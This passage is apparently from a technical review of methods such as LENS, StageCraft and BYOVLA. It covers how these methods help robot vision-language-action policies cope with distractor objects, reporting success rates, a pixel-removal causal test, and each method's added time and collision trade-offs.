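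One test of LENS added extra bowls to LIBERO tasks in which the robot has to move one particular bowl. Across 100 attempts, the extra bowls cut π0.5's success rate from 85% to 50%, and LENS raised it to 69%. The simulator supplied perfect object outlines, so LENS might do worse with a real detector.

On a physical arm, π0.5 had to put a named toy fruit in a bowl, with ten attempts for each of four fruits. It succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts without LENS and in 18 of 40 with it.

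In *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026), the robot clears selected distractors from the physical scene before the policy starts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, first receives ten earlier attempts by the policy, labelled as successes or failures. It groups the attempts by the objects present and keeps the groups with the highest success rate. In a new scene, it looks for the largest of these groups whose objects are all present, and the robot moves everything else into a bin.

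Suppose the policy always succeeded with the cups alone and with the cups and a cloth, but often failed with the cups and a toy. If all of these objects are on the table, the robot puts the toy in a bin and leaves the cloth. It also bins any object that appeared in none of the earlier attempts.

On a Franka arm with one to five distractors, StageCraft raised the success rates of π0.5 and SmolVLA by an average of 40 percentage points over three tasks. In simulation, it removed fewer objects when the policy was stronger. It made about three removals per attempt for a weak policy, whose success rate rose from 0% to 66%, and about one for a policy trained on five times as many demonstrations, whose success rate rose from 85% to 98%.

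The language model can also select the wrong objects to remove. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected the right ones in 95% of the physical attempts, but it had detailed instructions for comparing groups of objects. In 12 of 25 simulated attempts, an older Gemini model without those instructions removed a cup that the task required.

### Pixel removal as a causal test

Painting out a distractor changes the image but leaves the object on the table. If this restores success, the failure was visual, because any physical obstruction is still there. In the LENS experiment, the calculation is

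total loss: 85 − 50 = 35 points

recovered by changing pixels: 69 − 50 = 19 points

At least 19 of the 35 points therefore had a visual cause. BYOVLA restored Octo's full success rate in a scene with no obstructions, so the distractors there seem to have lowered it only by changing the camera image.

The test can show that a failure was visual, but it can't rule out a visual cause. The 16 points that LENS didn't recover may include collisions, but GPT-4o also sometimes kept a distractor, and painting one out can leave traces. Painting also can't restore what a distractor hides. If a mug covers half of a spoon, painting out the mug fills the space with table instead of the missing half of the spoon, so the visual failure can remain.

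A distractor can disrupt a policy's vision without being mistaken for the target. Octo, for example, missed the carrot but didn't reach for the orange. In the LENS test, however, the extra bowls could plausibly have been mistaken for the target.

The carrot task in Song and colleagues' experiment is harder to interpret, because painting over the surrounding objects lowered success. The policies may have used those objects as context, or the painting itself may have disrupted the policies. Painting over equally large areas of empty table would help distinguish these explanations, since it adds editing artifacts without removing any objects.

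StageCraft can't isolate the visual effect of distractors because physically removing them also removes them from the camera image. A direct comparison would involve running the same policy in the same scenes, once with the distractors painted out of the image and once with them physically removed. Any advantage of physical removal would come from collisions, occlusion or flaws in the painted-out images.

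### Delays and invisible obstacles

The table compares what the training-free methods add to a task.

| Method | Added time | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| BYOVLA | Up to 3 seconds for GPT-4o and about 2 seconds for the other steps | A threshold tuned in a few trials |
| Concept-Gated Visual Distillation | 4.9 seconds at the start, then 0.1 seconds per step | A list of likely distractors and a static scene |
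| Policy Contrastive Decoding | 0.4 seconds per step for π0 in simulation; physical tasks took 24% longer | A detector or a person to mark the target |
| LENS | About 1.8 seconds for GPT-4o, plus detection and painting | Outlines of the objects |
| StageCraft | About 200 seconds | Ten labelled attempts and movable distractors |

A few seconds at the start matter little in a one-minute task, but 200 seconds could easily last longer than the task. StageCraft is the only one of these methods that clears obstacles out of the robot's way.

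Painting over distractors, like masking them, hides obstacles that the arm can still hit. π0 often touches distractors even when it sees the full image, so painting may not make it much worse at avoiding them, but the results of the painting experiments don't include collision data. LENS handles this better by using a conventional planner, which still checks for collisions with the pruned objects.

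A stored background also causes problems when objects move. If the arm pushes an erased fork aside, Song and colleagues' system keeps painting over the fork's old position, and the fork becomes visible again in its new position. The system also pastes only the arm back into the image, so a spoon in the gripper could apparently vanish as it passes over an erased area. Updating the masks continuously would solve this, but Song and colleagues consider it currently too slow for real-time control.
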